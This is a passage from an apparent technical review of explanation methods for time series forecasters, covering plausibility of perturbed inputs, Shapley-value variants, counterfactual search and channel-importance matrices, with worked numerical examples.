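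For instance, moving the values of the smooth series 100.0, 100.2, 100.4 and 100.6 alternately down and up by 1 gives 99.0, 101.2, 99.4 and 101.6. No value changes by more than 1%, but the steps between them become about ten times as large. The forecast from g, which extends the latest slope, rises by 21, from 102.6 to 123.6, while the forecast from f, which repeats the latest value, rises by only 1.

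Perturbing periodic data can cause a similar problem. *Fre-CW* (2025), which designs attacks on forecasters, warns that random perturbations may expose an attack by breaking patterns such as periodicity. Analysts should also avoid breaking these patterns, because the forecaster may be responding to the break.

Adversarial perturbations are a worst case, since the attacker looks for them on purpose. An analyst who raises one hour by 1% is much less likely to find such a large response by accident. A counterfactual search is more likely to find one because, like the attacker, it looks for small changes with large effects. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in time series classifiers, where a search that aims only to change the label can produce meaningless noise. A gradient search for past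 values that produce a chosen forecast could fail in the same way.

A large change to the input may be realistic. A public holiday can lower electricity demand all day, and several years of training data will include many holidays. The size of a perturbation is therefore a poor guide to its plausibility. PAX-TS moves neighbouring time steps together, which avoids the sawtooth pattern that comes from changing them separately, but a local shift in one channel still leaves the channels tied to it unchanged.

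### When a pair of channels gets 347% of its value

Implausible inputs may also explain an odd result in the TempShap redundancy test. The two near-copies together got about their full joint value when Zhao and colleagues replaced single cells, but 347% of it when whole channels were replaced. The 347% figure varied widely between random seeds (± 124 percentage points), as did the ratio of credit between the copies (1.6 ± 1.3). The calculation covered all 256 possible sets of the eight channels, so sampling error in the Shapley values was not the reason. That leaves the two causes Zhao and colleagues name, which are the different sets of inputs and the distance of the altered windows from the data manifold.

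The forecaster g shows how the split between two equal inputs can become uneven. Let both inputs and the outcome be 1, let the replacement value be 0, and use the negative squared error as the payoff:

| Inputs kept | Forecast | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 |
| x₁ only | 11 | −100 |
| x₂ only | −10 | −121 |
| Both | 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values are 11 for x₁ and −10 for x₂, although the two inputs carry exactly the same information. The values add up to 1, the true gain in accuracy. Both come almost entirely from the two middle rows, where the sensors disagree.

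The large spread between seeds in the TempShap control is consistent with this explanation, because the model's response to separated copies may differ between training runs. But the control changes both the sets and the distance from the data, so it cannot show how much each contributed. Replacing single cells also separates the copies, yet it gave the pair close to its full value. To test the effect of implausibility alone, one could still remove whole channels but fill them with values that fit the remaining channels. If the share then fell to about 100%, the implausible windows would be the likely cause of the excess.

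### True to the model or true to the data

Some researchers think an explanation should include a model's response to implausible inputs. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use causal theory to argue that the replacement for a dropped input should be drawn independently of the remaining inputs. An analyst can set each input of a forecaster separately, even if the inputs never vary separately in real data, and the result is a fact about that forecaster. On this view, the +11 and −10 for g are correct, and an explanation that omits them is incomplete.

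*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that neither approach is right in general. An explanation that is *true to the model* breaks the links between inputs and credits only the inputs the model uses. One that is *true to the data* fills in removed inputs with values that are likely given the rest, so it also credits inputs that carry the same information as those the model uses. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* notes that the two approaches agree only when the inputs are independent.

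With the two sensors both at 100 and a training mean of 95, the Shapley values for the forecast are:

| Explanation | x₁ in f | x₂ in f | x₁ in g | x₂ in g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True to the model | 5 | 0 | 55 | −50 |
| True to the data | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The data-based scores are the same for both forecasters, which is desirable if only real windows matter. But they also assign importance to x₂ in f, which doesn't use it. Chen and colleagues found this effect in health survey records from 25,535 people. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years without body mass index as an input. The data-based scores still gave body mass index some importance because it was correlated with the inputs the model did use.

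Data-based methods can also miss inputs that the model uses. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods* includes a third forecaster that depends directly on the earlier value. WinIT, which fills removed readings with likely values, gave the earlier value a score of zero.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the choice with two applications. In the first, a bank's model predicts whether a borrower will default, and a rejected applicant wants to know what to change. They ranked each applicant's inputs once by each kind of score, then set up to ten inputs to their averages in ranked order. Following the model-based ranking reduced the predicted risk far more. This is expected because, in a linear model, the model-based score is exactly the effect of setting an input to its average. The test also assumes that an applicant can change one input without affecting the others.

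The second application is scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of them. They fitted a model that tends to select only a few genes from each correlated group. The data-based scores found more of the 40 genes than the model-based scores because they gave some credit to correlated genes that the model had left out. Model-based scores gave similar results when applied to a different model, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes. That model took seconds to fit, while the data-based calculation took six hours to prepare.

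Debugging a forecaster requires an explanation that is true to the model. If x₂ develops a fault and reads 3 units low, f is unaffected but the forecast from g rises by 30. An engineer can see this weakness in the scores of 55 and −50, but not in the data-based scores. Odd inputs may also be more common than they seem. If a meter sends zeros whenever its connection drops, the forecaster will receive windows containing zeros in use, so the engineer should test it on them.

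A grid operator who asks why tonight's forecast is high, however, would not be helped by learning that one sensor adds 55 while the other subtracts 50, when both sensors are working and agree. An explanation based on realistic windows would show that the forecast is high because the load is 5 above average. The operator should not conclude from this explanation that correcting x₂ would change the forecast, since under f it would not.

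An auditor may need both kinds of score. The model-based scores show whether a forecaster uses a forbidden input directly, and the data-based ones can reveal that it gets the same information from other inputs, as in the census example. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) criticises both approaches because the model-based scores are sensitive to the model's behaviour outside the data and the data-based ones depend too heavily on how the inputs are distributed. The paper's method still intervenes on the model's inputs but evaluates the model only where real data lie.

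## Ways to keep perturbed series realistic

There are several ways to base an explanation on realistic windows, from limiting the size of each change to using a forecaster that can handle missing input. They rule out different implausible windows, and most need something extra, such as a second model or a specially trained forecaster.

### Limits on size and smoothness

PAX-TS takes the least demanding approach, keeping each change small and spreading it over the neighbouring time steps. If all values are positive and the scale is 10%, no value changes by more than 10%. The method needs no data beyond the window, but this is also its weakness, because the amplitude weight compares each neighbour only with the value at the centre of that window, not with the data distribution.

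Suppose two windows contain identical numbers, all around 230, but one records mains voltage in volts and the other a wind farm's output in megawatts. PAX-TS changes both in the same way, raising the centre by 23. The result is an ordinary hour for the wind farm, but a mains supply that normally stays within a few volts would have to be faulty to produce it.

The analyst can instead take the limits from the training data, for example by rejecting any window with an hour-to-hour change larger than 99% of those in that data. This rules out most unrealistic jumps but not unrealistic combinations of values across channels.

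A limit on the size of a perturbation can even exclude the more plausible of two windows while allowing the other. Suppose two channels have zero mean, unit variance and a correlation of 0.8. Starting from the mean, raising x₁ by 1 moves the window a straight-line distance of 1. Raising x₂ by 0.8 as well increases that distance to 1.28, but the resulting window is more typical of the data. The *Mahalanobis distance*, which accounts for correlations, is 1.67 for the first window and 1 for the second. If the correlation is 0.98 and x₂ rises by 0.98 instead, these distances are 5.0 and 1.

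### Moving related values together

Econometricians have a standard way to deal with variables that move together. In 1996 Koop, Pesaran and Potter introduced the *generalised impulse response*, which compares two expected futures:

response = E[future | shock and history] − E[future | history]

The calculation averages over the values the other shocks are likely to take alongside the chosen one, rather than holding those shocks at zero.

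An analyst can treat a forecaster's input in the same way, by raising one channel and moving the others by the amount one would expect. If the channels are jointly normal, raising x₁ by δ means raising x₂ by ρ × (σ₂ / σ₁) × δ, where ρ is their correlation and σ₁ and σ₂ are their standard deviations. With unit variances and a correlation of 0.8, raising x₁ by 1 has these effects:

| Forecast | Change if x₂ stays | Change if x₂ moves as expected |
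|---|---|---|
| x₁ − x₂ | 1 | 0.2 |
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | 1.8 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.8 |

For the forecast x₁ − x₂, both 1 and 0.2 are correct answers. The forecast would rise by 1 if the first sensor drifted up by 1 while the second stayed the same. The 0.2 is the average difference between the forecasts for real windows whose x₁ values differ by 1.

The other two rows show the drawbacks of this realism. When the forecaster ignores x₁, x₁ still scores 0.8 because it indicates what x₂ is likely to be. When the forecast is x₁ + x₂, each channel scores 1.8, for a total of 3.6, although raising both by 1 raises the forecast by only 2. Scores from joint shifts therefore cannot be added up as shares of the forecast.

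The same calculation can replace the fixed weights that PAX-TS uses for neighbouring time steps. In a flat window, these weights are 0.78 one step away and 0.37 two steps away for every series. If the correlation between two values is multiplied by 0.9 with each step, the expected movements are 0.9 and 0.81. With a factor of 0.3, they are 0.3 and 0.09. In hourly load data, an unusually high evening often goes with high evenings on the days around it, so a realistic shift would raise those too. But the more steps move together, the harder it is to tell which one mattered.

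A single correlation can also be misleading. Load often rises with temperature in summer and falls with it in winter, so the correlation over a whole year may be close to zero. A joint shift based on that correlation would barely change the load in either season. The analyst could estimate the relationship separately for each season, or from past windows similar to the one being explained. Even then, the shift reflects how load and temperature usually vary together, which may differ from the effect of changing the temperature.

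### Filling gaps with likely values

*Conditional imputation* applies the same idea to removed inputs. The analyst fits a model of the input data, uses it to draw likely values for the removed cells given the remaining ones, and averages the forecasts over many draws. In the example above, if x₁ is 2 and the analyst removes x₂, the draws are centred on 1.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6.

For a nonlinear forecaster, filling the gap with the expected value, 1.6, gives a different result from averaging the forecasts over the draws. If the forecast is x₂ squared, filling in 1.6 gives 2.56, whereas the average over the draws is 2.92. Expected values also make a series smoother than real data, so a forecaster that responds to volatility would respond as if the filled stretch were unusually calm.

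The filled windows are only as realistic as the model that fills them, and averaging over draws requires more forward passes. Redundant inputs still need Shapley values, because conditional imputation restores a removed input's original value when the remaining inputs determine it exactly, so the forecast does not change.

Drawing each input independently can produce unrealistic series. In their 2025 work on load forecasts, Hertel and colleagues give the examples of Monday midnight followed by Friday noon and a winter day that reaches 30 °C. Constant replacement values are no better for calendar inputs, because they make every day of the week the same day.

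They also tested a compromise that needs no model of the data. It replaces a day of load with 24 consecutive hours from the training set, replaces the whole temperature curve with another real one, and shifts all the hours of the day by the same amount. Each piece is realistic, but a July temperature curve may end up beside January loads. On synthetic data with known importances, the compromise was no more accurate than independent sampling. Both got the importance of the main inputs wrong, and the compromise also gave some importance to two covariates that were pure noise, which independent sampling had correctly rated as unimportant.

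### Rearranging blocks and changing waves

NVExplain, the method of Li and colleagues, makes perturbed windows from the series itself in two ways. *Block resampling* cuts a series into stretches and joins randomly chosen ones into a new window, which preserves the patterns inside each stretch. The second way uses a *Fourier transform* to rewrite the window as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (height) and a phase (timing), and then changes the amplitudes. If a load swings 20 megawatts either side of its mean each day, raising the daily wave's amplitude by 10% makes the swing 22 megawatts and leaves the peak at the same hour.

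Li and colleagues say the result preserves continuity and seasonal structure, but neither step guarantees this. The series can jump sharply where two blocks meet, and a block that began at midnight can end up starting at noon unless the blocks are whole days. Changing the amplitudes can also produce impossible values. In a rainfall series, the waves cancel out exactly in a dry month, which makes its value zero. After their amplitudes change, they no longer cancel, so the dry month may get a little rain or a negative amount.

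Both steps change many cells at once, so NVExplain separates the cells' effects by fitting a sparse linear model to the forecasts for each channel and forecast step. The fit gives more weight to perturbed windows whose internal representations in the forecaster are close to that of the original window.

Li and colleagues compared this surrogate version with another version of NVExplain that uses no perturbed series. The latter tracks how far the forecaster's internal (latent) state moves as the window rolls forward in time. To test an explanation, they replaced its top-ranked time steps with the dataset mean. A forecast step passed if it moved by more than a set minimum, and by clearly more than when they replaced random or low-ranked steps. The table gives the percentage of steps that passed, and includes TimeSHAP, which replaces inputs with the mean:

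| Dataset | Latent-state version | Surrogate version | TimeSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 (electricity) | 99.1 | 96.8 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 88.9 | 59.9 | 67.6 |
| Illness | 67.1 | 50.6 | 44.4 |
| Weather | 96.3 | 72.1 | 64.8 |

The surrogate version scored below the latent-state version on all four datasets. Li and colleagues attribute this to the linear model, which fits poorly where the forecaster is strongly nonlinear. The comparison with TimeSHAP is more relevant to realism, and each method did better on two datasets. This is still weak evidence, because the test replaces inputs with the mean and may therefore favour methods that explain the forecaster's response to such implausible windows.

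### Learned perturbations

An analyst can also train a neural network to produce the replacement values. In the method by Enguehard, each cell has a mask value m between 0 and 1, and the perturbed window is:

x′ = m × x + (1 − m) × NN(x)

A mask value of 1 keeps the original value, and 0 uses the network's replacement, NN(x). Training adjusts the mask and the network together to minimise the sum of the size of the mask, the size of the replacements and the change in the prediction. The cells that keep a high mask value are the ones the model's prediction depends on. Without the penalty on the size of the replacements, the network could copy the window, and the mask could then be zero everywhere without affecting the prediction.

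In Enguehard's motivating example, a good replacement would turn a regular spike into another regular spike. But none of the three terms measures realism, and the second pulls the replacements towards zero. The network will recreate the spike only if no other way of keeping the prediction unchanged gives a lower loss.

Enguehard tested the method on two tasks, neither of which was forecasting. The first used synthetic series in which a hidden state determined which of two channels set the label. The method found more of the important cells than any of the nine others, with an average recall of 0.78. DynaMask, an earlier method with a learned mask and fixed replacements, had a recall of 0.76. The method's average precision was 0.89, below the best score of 0.93.

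The second task was to explain a model that predicts deaths in hospital from 48 hours of a patient's measurements. Enguehard replaced the top-ranked 20% of cells and measured the change in the model's predictions as a cross-entropy, where higher is better:

| Replacement during training | Test fills cells with the patient's average | Test fills cells with zero |
|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere, no network | 0.116 | 0.305 |
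| Network reading forwards only | 0.122 | 0.344 |
| Network reading in both directions | 0.118 | 0.318 |
| Best of the other methods | 0.098 | 0.128 |

The method achieved most of its improvement over the other methods without a learned replacement. Enguehard suggests that zeros worked well because the data were normalised, so a zero was the average over all patients, and substituting that average removes more information than substituting a patient's own average.

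Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Time Series via Contrastive and Locally Sparse Perturbations*, argue that a replacement too close to the original can preserve the information it should remove. Their method, ContraLSP, sorts the replacements for many series into two clusters and trains each one to move away from its own cluster and towards the other. It also pushes mask values towards 0 or 1 and smooths them over time.

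ContraLSP found more of the important cells than Enguehard's method in a synthetic regression task where only a few time steps mattered, with an average recall of 0.97 against 0.88. On the hospital data, when the test filled cells with averages, ContraLSP's cross-entropy was 0.127 and that of Enguehard's method was 0.118. However, the contrast between clusters contributed little, since removing it lowered precision and recall by at most 0.02 in the two tasks where Liu and colleagues tried this.

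Liu and colleagues also used a density score and a divergence to measure how closely each kind of replacement matched the original data. They tested one dataset in which few time steps mattered and another in which few channels did. The density score is a log-likelihood under a distribution fitted to the original samples, and values closer to zero are better here. The divergence compares the distributions of the perturbed and original data, and lower values are better.

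| Replacement | Density score (few steps) | Divergence (few steps) | Density score (few channels) | Divergence (few channels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | −25.2 | 0.052 | −23.4 | 0.042 |
| Mean | −30.8 | 0.073 | −26.4 | 0.059 |
| Enguehard's method | −22.5 | 0.022 | −19.1 | 0.010 |
| ContraLSP | −23.3 | 0.039 | −22.7 | 0.039 |

ContraLSP's replacements were more realistic than zeros or means but less realistic than Enguehard's. Liu and colleagues respond that Enguehard's network builds each replacement from the current sample alone, so the replacement may still contain that sample's information. Making a replacement realistic conflicts with removing information, because the most realistic replacement for a window is the window itself, which removes nothing.

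### Withholding inputs

Some forecasters can run without the removed inputs, so nothing has to replace them. Many time series foundation models accept a shorter history or fewer covariates, and some accept gaps. Hertel, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Load Forecasting with Covariate-Informed Time Series Foundation Models*, used this flexibility to compute Shapley values for Chronos-2, a model from Amazon, and TabPFN-TS, which adapts a model for tabular data to forecasting. Both models predicted the next 24 hours of electricity load in the German state of Baden-Württemberg.

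They divided the inputs into seven groups, four covering different periods of past load and three covering the covariates. To withhold the oldest load, they shortened the history. To withhold a later period, they marked it as missing for Chronos-2 and deleted the rows for TabPFN-TS. They left withheld covariates out entirely. Seven groups give 128 possible sets, few enough to run them all. When nothing remained, they used the average load over roughly the past year as the forecast. These are the shares of the total absolute Shapley values over a year of forecasts:

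| Input group | Chronos-2 | TabPFN-TS |
|---|---|---|
| Load more than four weeks ago | 23.6% | 29.2% |
| Load two to four weeks ago | 23.4% | 18.7% |
| Load two to seven days ago | 19.9% | 18.6% |
| Load on the last day | 22.3% | 20.6% |
| Holidays and Sundays | 4.5% | 6.5% |
| Temperature | 3.6% | 3.8% |
| Sunlight | 2.7% | 2.7% |

The four periods of load have similar shares for Chronos-2, but removing each one alone would not necessarily affect the forecast equally. The calculation starts from a constant average load, so the first period added supplies the daily cycle. If any of the four can supply it, the Shapley value divides the credit among them.

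The small shares for the covariates are averages over the year, which understate the covariates' value. Without covariates, the mean absolute error of Chronos-2 rose from 156 to 214 megawatts. Hertel and colleagues found that the covariates contributed most on particular days, for instance around holidays or when the weather differed from the day before.

The explanations of single days are more informative. On 6 January, a public holiday in the state, the holiday marker lowered the Chronos-2 forecast. On 7 January the marker raised the forecast, but the low load on the holiday lowered it, and the forecast was too low. On cold days, a rise in temperature from the day before lowered both models' forecasts, as expected where people use electric heating. Less sunlight raised the forecasts, because rooftop solar panels were supplying less of the demand. The models differed on Sundays, which shared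 a marker with holidays. TabPFN-TS relied on the marker, while Chronos-2 seems to have inferred the weekly pattern from past load.

### Whether the forecaster knows such gaps

A model that accepts gaps may still handle them badly if similar ones were rare in its training. Chronos-2 fills missing values with zeros and adds a flag that marks them as missing. The same kind of flag marks the future values that the model has to predict (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026, *Chronos-2*), so it was common in training. Withholding the last day of load is therefore similar to requesting a two-day forecast and using only the second day.

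Withholding the load from two to four weeks ago is different because it leaves a 504-hour gap with real data on both sides. The original technical report, *Chronos-2* (2025), describes training on selected real datasets and extensive synthetic data. The synthetic generators combine trends, seasons and irregularities, or simulate series from random causal graphs. These series have no gaps unless someone removes values afterwards, so the presence of a missing-value flag does not by itself show that the model learned to handle three-week gaps.

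An analyst can check how well a model forecasts without a given period by withholding that period from many past windows and measuring the error. Hertel and colleagues did something similar by shortening the history. With one week of history, Chronos-2 beat a simple baseline, the load on the last day of the same type. TabPFN-TS needed at least two weeks to beat it. In a quarter of the 128 sets, the model has at most one week of load, so the TabPFN-TS scores are probably based partly on forecasts worse than the baseline.

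The more reliable solution is to train the forecaster on incomplete inputs. Hertel and colleagues did this in 2025 with SHAPformer, a transformer that ignores absent inputs by giving them zero attention weight. During training, each past day and each covariate had a 50% chance of being hidden. They warn that without such training the model could behave arbitrarily when an input is absent. SHAPformer was slightly less accurate than an ordinary transformer, with a root mean squared error of 265.9 megawatts compared with 263.1.

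This training is also why SHAPformer needs no second model to fill the gaps. The output of a forecaster that learns to minimise its squared error on random subsets of the inputs should approach the average outcome given each subset. Conditional imputation estimates a similar quantity by filling in the missing inputs. On synthetic data, SHAPformer's importances were close to the correct ones, except that it underestimated the importance of the month.

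Hertel and colleagues argue that SHAPformer's explanations are true to both the model and the data. This is plausible, but an analyst cannot use SHAPformer to explain a forecaster that is already in service. On real load data, past load had much more importance in SHAPformer's explanations than in the sampling methods' explanations of the ordinary transformer. Both the forecaster and the explanation method differed, so the comparison does not show which was responsible.

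### Searching for a window that gives a chosen forecast

Realism matters most in a counterfactual search, which tends to find weaknesses in the forecaster. Instead of searching separately for each window, ConTex, by Voets and colleagues, trains a neural network once for each forecaster and dataset. The network takes the window, the current forecast and the target as input, and outputs which time steps to change and by how much. Its training rewards forecasts inside the target band and penalises large or widespread changes. The training does not compare the altered window with real data, and Voets and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not explicitly enforce plausibility.

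They compared ConTex with the gradient search of Wang and colleagues and with a simple alternative, which looks through the dataset for the nearest real window whose forecast meets the target (or comes closest to it). These are the results for N-HiTS, a neural forecaster, on NN5, a set of daily cash machine withdrawals:

| Method | Forecast steps inside the band | Input steps left unchanged | Distance from the original window |
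|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search | 52% | 37% | 4.1 |
| ConTex | 97% | 45% | 16.0 |
| Nearest suitable real window | 91% | 4% | 14.6 |

The gradient search made the smallest changes but often missed the target, so its short distance means little. ConTex moved further from the original than the real window, which is realistic by construction. Its advantage was leaving nearly half of the steps unchanged, which makes the change easier to describe but may create breaks between the altered and unaltered parts. On the electricity data, ConTex had a clearer advantage, with a distance of 20.3 compared with 53.8 for the real window. Real windows are a good option when the dataset contains a close match. Otherwise, they still give the analyst a useful standard for comparison.

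In *Navigating Time's Possibilities*, Zuin and Veloso (2024) search for plausible future paths of the input variables that would lead to the desired outcome, rather than editing the past. For each input, they train models that predict different quantiles of its next value, such as the median or the value it should exceed only one time in ten. A candidate solution is a list of quantiles, one for each variable at each future step. A genetic algorithm repeatedly scores the candidates on how close they come to the target, how similar they are to the present and how likely they are, then combines and mutates the better ones.

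One study applied a path-finding algorithm to a vacuum system in a Brazilian food factory, with 33 variables recorded every three seconds. In one case, the pressure was about to rise too far, and the target was 5 pascals within 30 seconds. The algorithm found a path to 5.87 pascals, within the accepted range of 4 to 6, with an estimated likelihood of 42.9%. It found a path that met the constraints in 28 of 30 repeated runs.

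The quantile models keep each step within the range that past data support, and each prediction builds on the previous steps, but the resulting series can still be unrealistic. One variable may follow its 90th percentile while a closely related one follows its 10th, or a single variable may alternate between high and low quantiles. Zuin and Veloso measure likelihood by how far each step is from the median, which does not detect either problem. By this measure, the most likely path is the median at every step, which is smoother than real sensor readings. Even a realistic path may not be the one the plant would follow if the operators changed its settings.

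### Measuring plausibility

All these methods need a check that their windows are realistic. One check is the distance from a perturbed window to the nearest real ones. *Towards plausibility in time series counterfactual explanations* (Kostrzewa, Galus and Zięba, 2026) uses the average distance to the ten nearest series, measured with *dynamic time warping*, which stretches and compresses time to find the best match between two series. It also reports the share of altered series that an isolation forest, an algorithm that detects outliers, classifies as normal.

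Their work concerns classifiers, and the ten series come from the class that the explanation should reach. Their search includes a version of the warped distance, which makes the results more realistic but requires larger changes. On CBF, a standard synthetic dataset, the warped distance was 0.19, compared with 1.42 and 2.40 for two earlier methods. The straight-line distance from the original was 1.07, about twice that of the earlier methods.

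These measures can mislead. On a dataset of arm movements, the isolation forest accepted every series produced by the earlier method Glacier, but none of them had changed the classifier's prediction. A series that is left almost untouched will always look realistic, so the analyst should report plausibility together with the share of explanations that changed the prediction as intended. Kostrzewa and colleagues report that their method has the best warped distance on every dataset, but on the earthquake data its distance was 0.775, compared with 0.288 for M-CELS, another earlier method. M-CELS changed the prediction in only 17% of those cases.

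*What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) surveys many such methods for classifiers and lists forecasting as future work. Some of the measures need adapting before they are used with forecasts. For example, dynamic time warping can match a perturbed load peak at 16:00 with a real one at 19:00, although the forecaster may treat them very differently. For a series tied to the calendar, the analyst should compare each window hour by hour, and only with windows that start at the same time of day and on the same day of the week.

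The analyst also needs to measure how far real windows are from their own nearest neighbours, to learn what distance is normal. A distance over the whole window can still hide a local fault. Suppose a week of hourly load typically differs from the nearest real week by 10 megawatts in each hour, which gives a straight-line distance of 130. If a perturbation makes one hour differ by 50 megawatts instead, the distance rises only to 139. Measured over just the three hours around the fault, it rises from 17 to 52. Measuring short stretches as well as the whole window would catch such faults.

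## Perturbing many channels and what it costs

A load forecasting model may also use temperature, sunlight and the load of neighbouring regions. The analyst may want to know which channels affect which forecasts. PAX-TS can show this by shifting every time step of every channel in turn. That takes 841 forward passes for a small window with seven channels, and hundreds of thousands for some common benchmarks.

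### From single cells to a channel matrix

Kreuzer and colleagues' Algorithm 2 extends their maps of time steps to several channels. The analyst applies the usual local shifts to one channel at a time, leaves the others unchanged and computes the change ratios for every forecast step of every channel. For each pair of channels, they then average the absolute values of the ratios over all input steps, forecast steps and scales.

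The result is a matrix with one row for each shifted channel and one column for each forecast channel, so seven channels give 49 entries. In the PAX-TS experiments, each entry is the average of 2,400 ratios per window (20 input steps × 20 forecast steps × 6 scales). The diagonal entries show how strongly each channel's past affects its own forecast.

The entries are comparable only if the channels share a scale. In original units, the effect of temperature on load is in megawatts per degree, while the effect of load on itself has no units. Standardising the channels before calculating the ratios puts every entry in standard deviations of one channel per standard deviation of another.

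The published example uses iTransformer on ETTh1, which has seven channels. Two links between channels stand out, from channel 5 to channels 0 and 2, and both are stronger than the effects of channels 0 and 2 on their own forecasts. Kreuzer and colleagues also plotted the effect of channel 5 on channel 0 step by step. Some scores are strongly positive and others strongly negative, and the last input step of channel 5 affects the whole forecast. The scores for channel 1 are much closer to zero.

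### What the averages hide

The matrix cannot show the signs or the timing that are visible in the step-by-step map. Suppose a load forecaster reads the last 20 temperatures, and the analyst raises each of them by 1 degree separately, without smoothing. Three forecasters that use temperature in different ways would get the same matrix entry:

| What temperature adds to the load forecast | Matrix entry | Effect of 1 degree more throughout |
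|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × (last value − the value before it) | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 × (last value + the value before it) | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.05 × the sum of all 20 values | 0.05 | 1 |

The matrix uses absolute values, so it does not distinguish a forecaster that responds to the latest change in temperature from one that responds to its level. It also does not show whether the forecaster uses two recent values or all 20, because it averages over time steps. Since it averages over the horizon too, it does not show whether a channel matters for the next hour or for the same hour tomorrow.

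In the ETTh1 example, channel 5 has both positive and negative effects on channel 0, so raising the whole of channel 5 could change the forecast much less than the matrix entry suggests.

A large entry also does not mean that the forecast's accuracy depends on that channel. *Rethinking Cross-Channel Importance in Time-Series Forecasting* (Choi, Park and Cho, 2026) tested iTransformer on ETTh1 by replacing a channel's history with the same channel's history from another window. Each series stays realistic but no longer matches the rest of the input. Replacing all the channels except the target raised the squared error at the last forecast step by 1.9% for a horizon of 336 hours and by 4.0% for 720 hours. Replacing the target's own history raised it by 93% and 82%. These tests used longer windows and much longer horizons than the PAX-TS experiments, so the results do not contradict each other.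 But the matrix does not show that channel 5 contributes more to the accuracy of channel 0's forecast than channel 0's own past does.

The matrix can also miss channels that matter together. On Electricity, a dataset with 321 channels, replacing one other channel at a time raised iTransformer's error at the last of 192 steps by an average of only 0.029%. Replacing all the other channels at once raised it by 53%. Part of this gap may arise because squared errors grow faster than the changes that cause them, but it also fits a forecaster that can get the same information from many channels. For such a forecaster, a matrix built by shifting one channel at a time could look almost empty off the diagonal. Replacing all the other channels together checks for this and takes only one extra forward pass per window.

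### Why a strong link need not be causal

The PAX-TS matrix shows whether the productivity forecast changes when someone edits the temperature readings. This is narrower than one of the questions that Kreuzer and colleagues say PAX-TS can answer, "Is there a correlation between productivity and indoor temperature?" A load forecaster may respond to a neighbouring region's load because both regions have the same weather. Switching off factories in that region would not change the local load, even if it changed the forecast.

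Channel rankings depend heavily on which forecaster the analyst examines. Choi, Park and Cho compared three neural forecasters on 393 pairs of channels, scoring each pair by how much the error rose when they replaced one channel's history. The median rank correlations between forecasters were −0.09, −0.01 and 0.10. Random variation in the test explains little of this disagreement, because repeating the test on the same forecaster with different replacement histories gave median correlations between 0.61 and 0.98. If the scores reflected links in the real system, accurate forecasters trained on the same data should rank the channels similarly.

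A forecaster can even respond to values in another channel that contain no useful information. *When Time Series Foundation Models Fail Under Cross-Channel Dependence* (Choi, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tested five foundation models on synthetic data. In one test, the target repeated another channel after a delay of eight steps, and the models had to forecast the next eight steps. The other channel's past values contained all the information needed for the forecast, so its future values were irrelevant. Changing those future values still changed the forecasts of all five models.

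The opposite error also occurred. With only the other channel's past, a linear regression had a mean absolute error of 0.001, while TiRex-2, one of the foundation models, had an error of 0.801. Without that channel, TiRex-2's error was 0.804. A perturbation test would correctly show that TiRex-2 barely uses the channel, but an analyst would be wrong to conclude that the channel is unrelated to the target.

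### Counting forward passes

The number of forward passes for one window is:

forward passes = channels × time steps × scales + 1

The extra pass is for the original window. With the PAX-TS settings, a seven-channel window takes 7 × 20 × 6 + 1 = 841 passes. The next table applies the formula to benchmarks used by Choi, Park and Cho, whose windows have 96 steps, again with six scales:

| Dataset | Channels | Forward passes per window |
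|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 7 | 4,033 |
| Weather | 21 | 12,097 |
| Electricity | 321 | 184,897 |
| PeMS07 (road traffic) | 883 | 508,609 |

Storage can also be a problem. On Electricity with a 96-step horizon, a full map from every input cell to every output cell would contain 950 million ratios for each scale. Algorithm 2 avoids storing them all if the software averages the ratios as it computes them, since the final matrix has only 103,041 entries.

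For exact Shapley values, the number of passes doubles with every added input. In TempShap, by Zhao and colleagues, each pair of sampled orders takes two passes for every cell plus two more. The table shows how the three approaches grow with the number of inputs that get separate scores:

| Method | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 336 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local shifts, six scales | 61 | 121 | 2,017 |
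| TempShap, 3 pairs of orders | 66 | 126 | 2,022 |
| TempShap, 32 pairs of orders | 704 | 1,344 | 21,568 |
| Exact Shapley values | 1,024 | 1,048,576 | about 10¹⁰¹ |

Kreuzer and colleagues use this exponential growth as an argument against ShapTime, which calculates exact Shapley values. The argument is fair if the analyst wants a score for each of 20 time steps, but ShapTime is intended for about ten segments, which need only about a thousand passes.

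TempShap's computation grows linearly with the number of pairs, and halving the sampling error takes about four times as many pairs. With 32 pairs, the relative error was about 4% for an LSTM on the Jena weather data and 36% for a transformer on exchange rates. The number of passes needed for a reliable explanation therefore depends on the forecaster, and the analyst may not know it in advance.

### Measured run times

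Kreuzer and colleagues report that Algorithm 2 generally took less than a minute per dataset, but their multivariate datasets had only six or seven channels and their windows had 20 steps. If the time grows in proportion to the number of passes, a run that takes one minute on ETTh1 would take about 3.7 hours for the same number of Electricity windows with 96 steps, and ten hours for PeMS07. These estimates are too low, because each pass also takes longer with more channels. For example, iTransformer compares each channel with every channel, including itself, which means 49 comparisons for seven channels and 103,041 for 321.

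The choice of forecaster can affect running time even more. On an Nvidia A100 GPU, total inference time over all ten datasets was 1.08 seconds for iTransformer, 8.89 for MultiPatchFormer, 20.57 for TimeMixer and 1,390 for TimesFM. Kreuzer and colleagues call PAX-TS suitable for real-time use, which is plausible with iTransformer but harder to defend with TimesFM, which takes over a thousand times as long.

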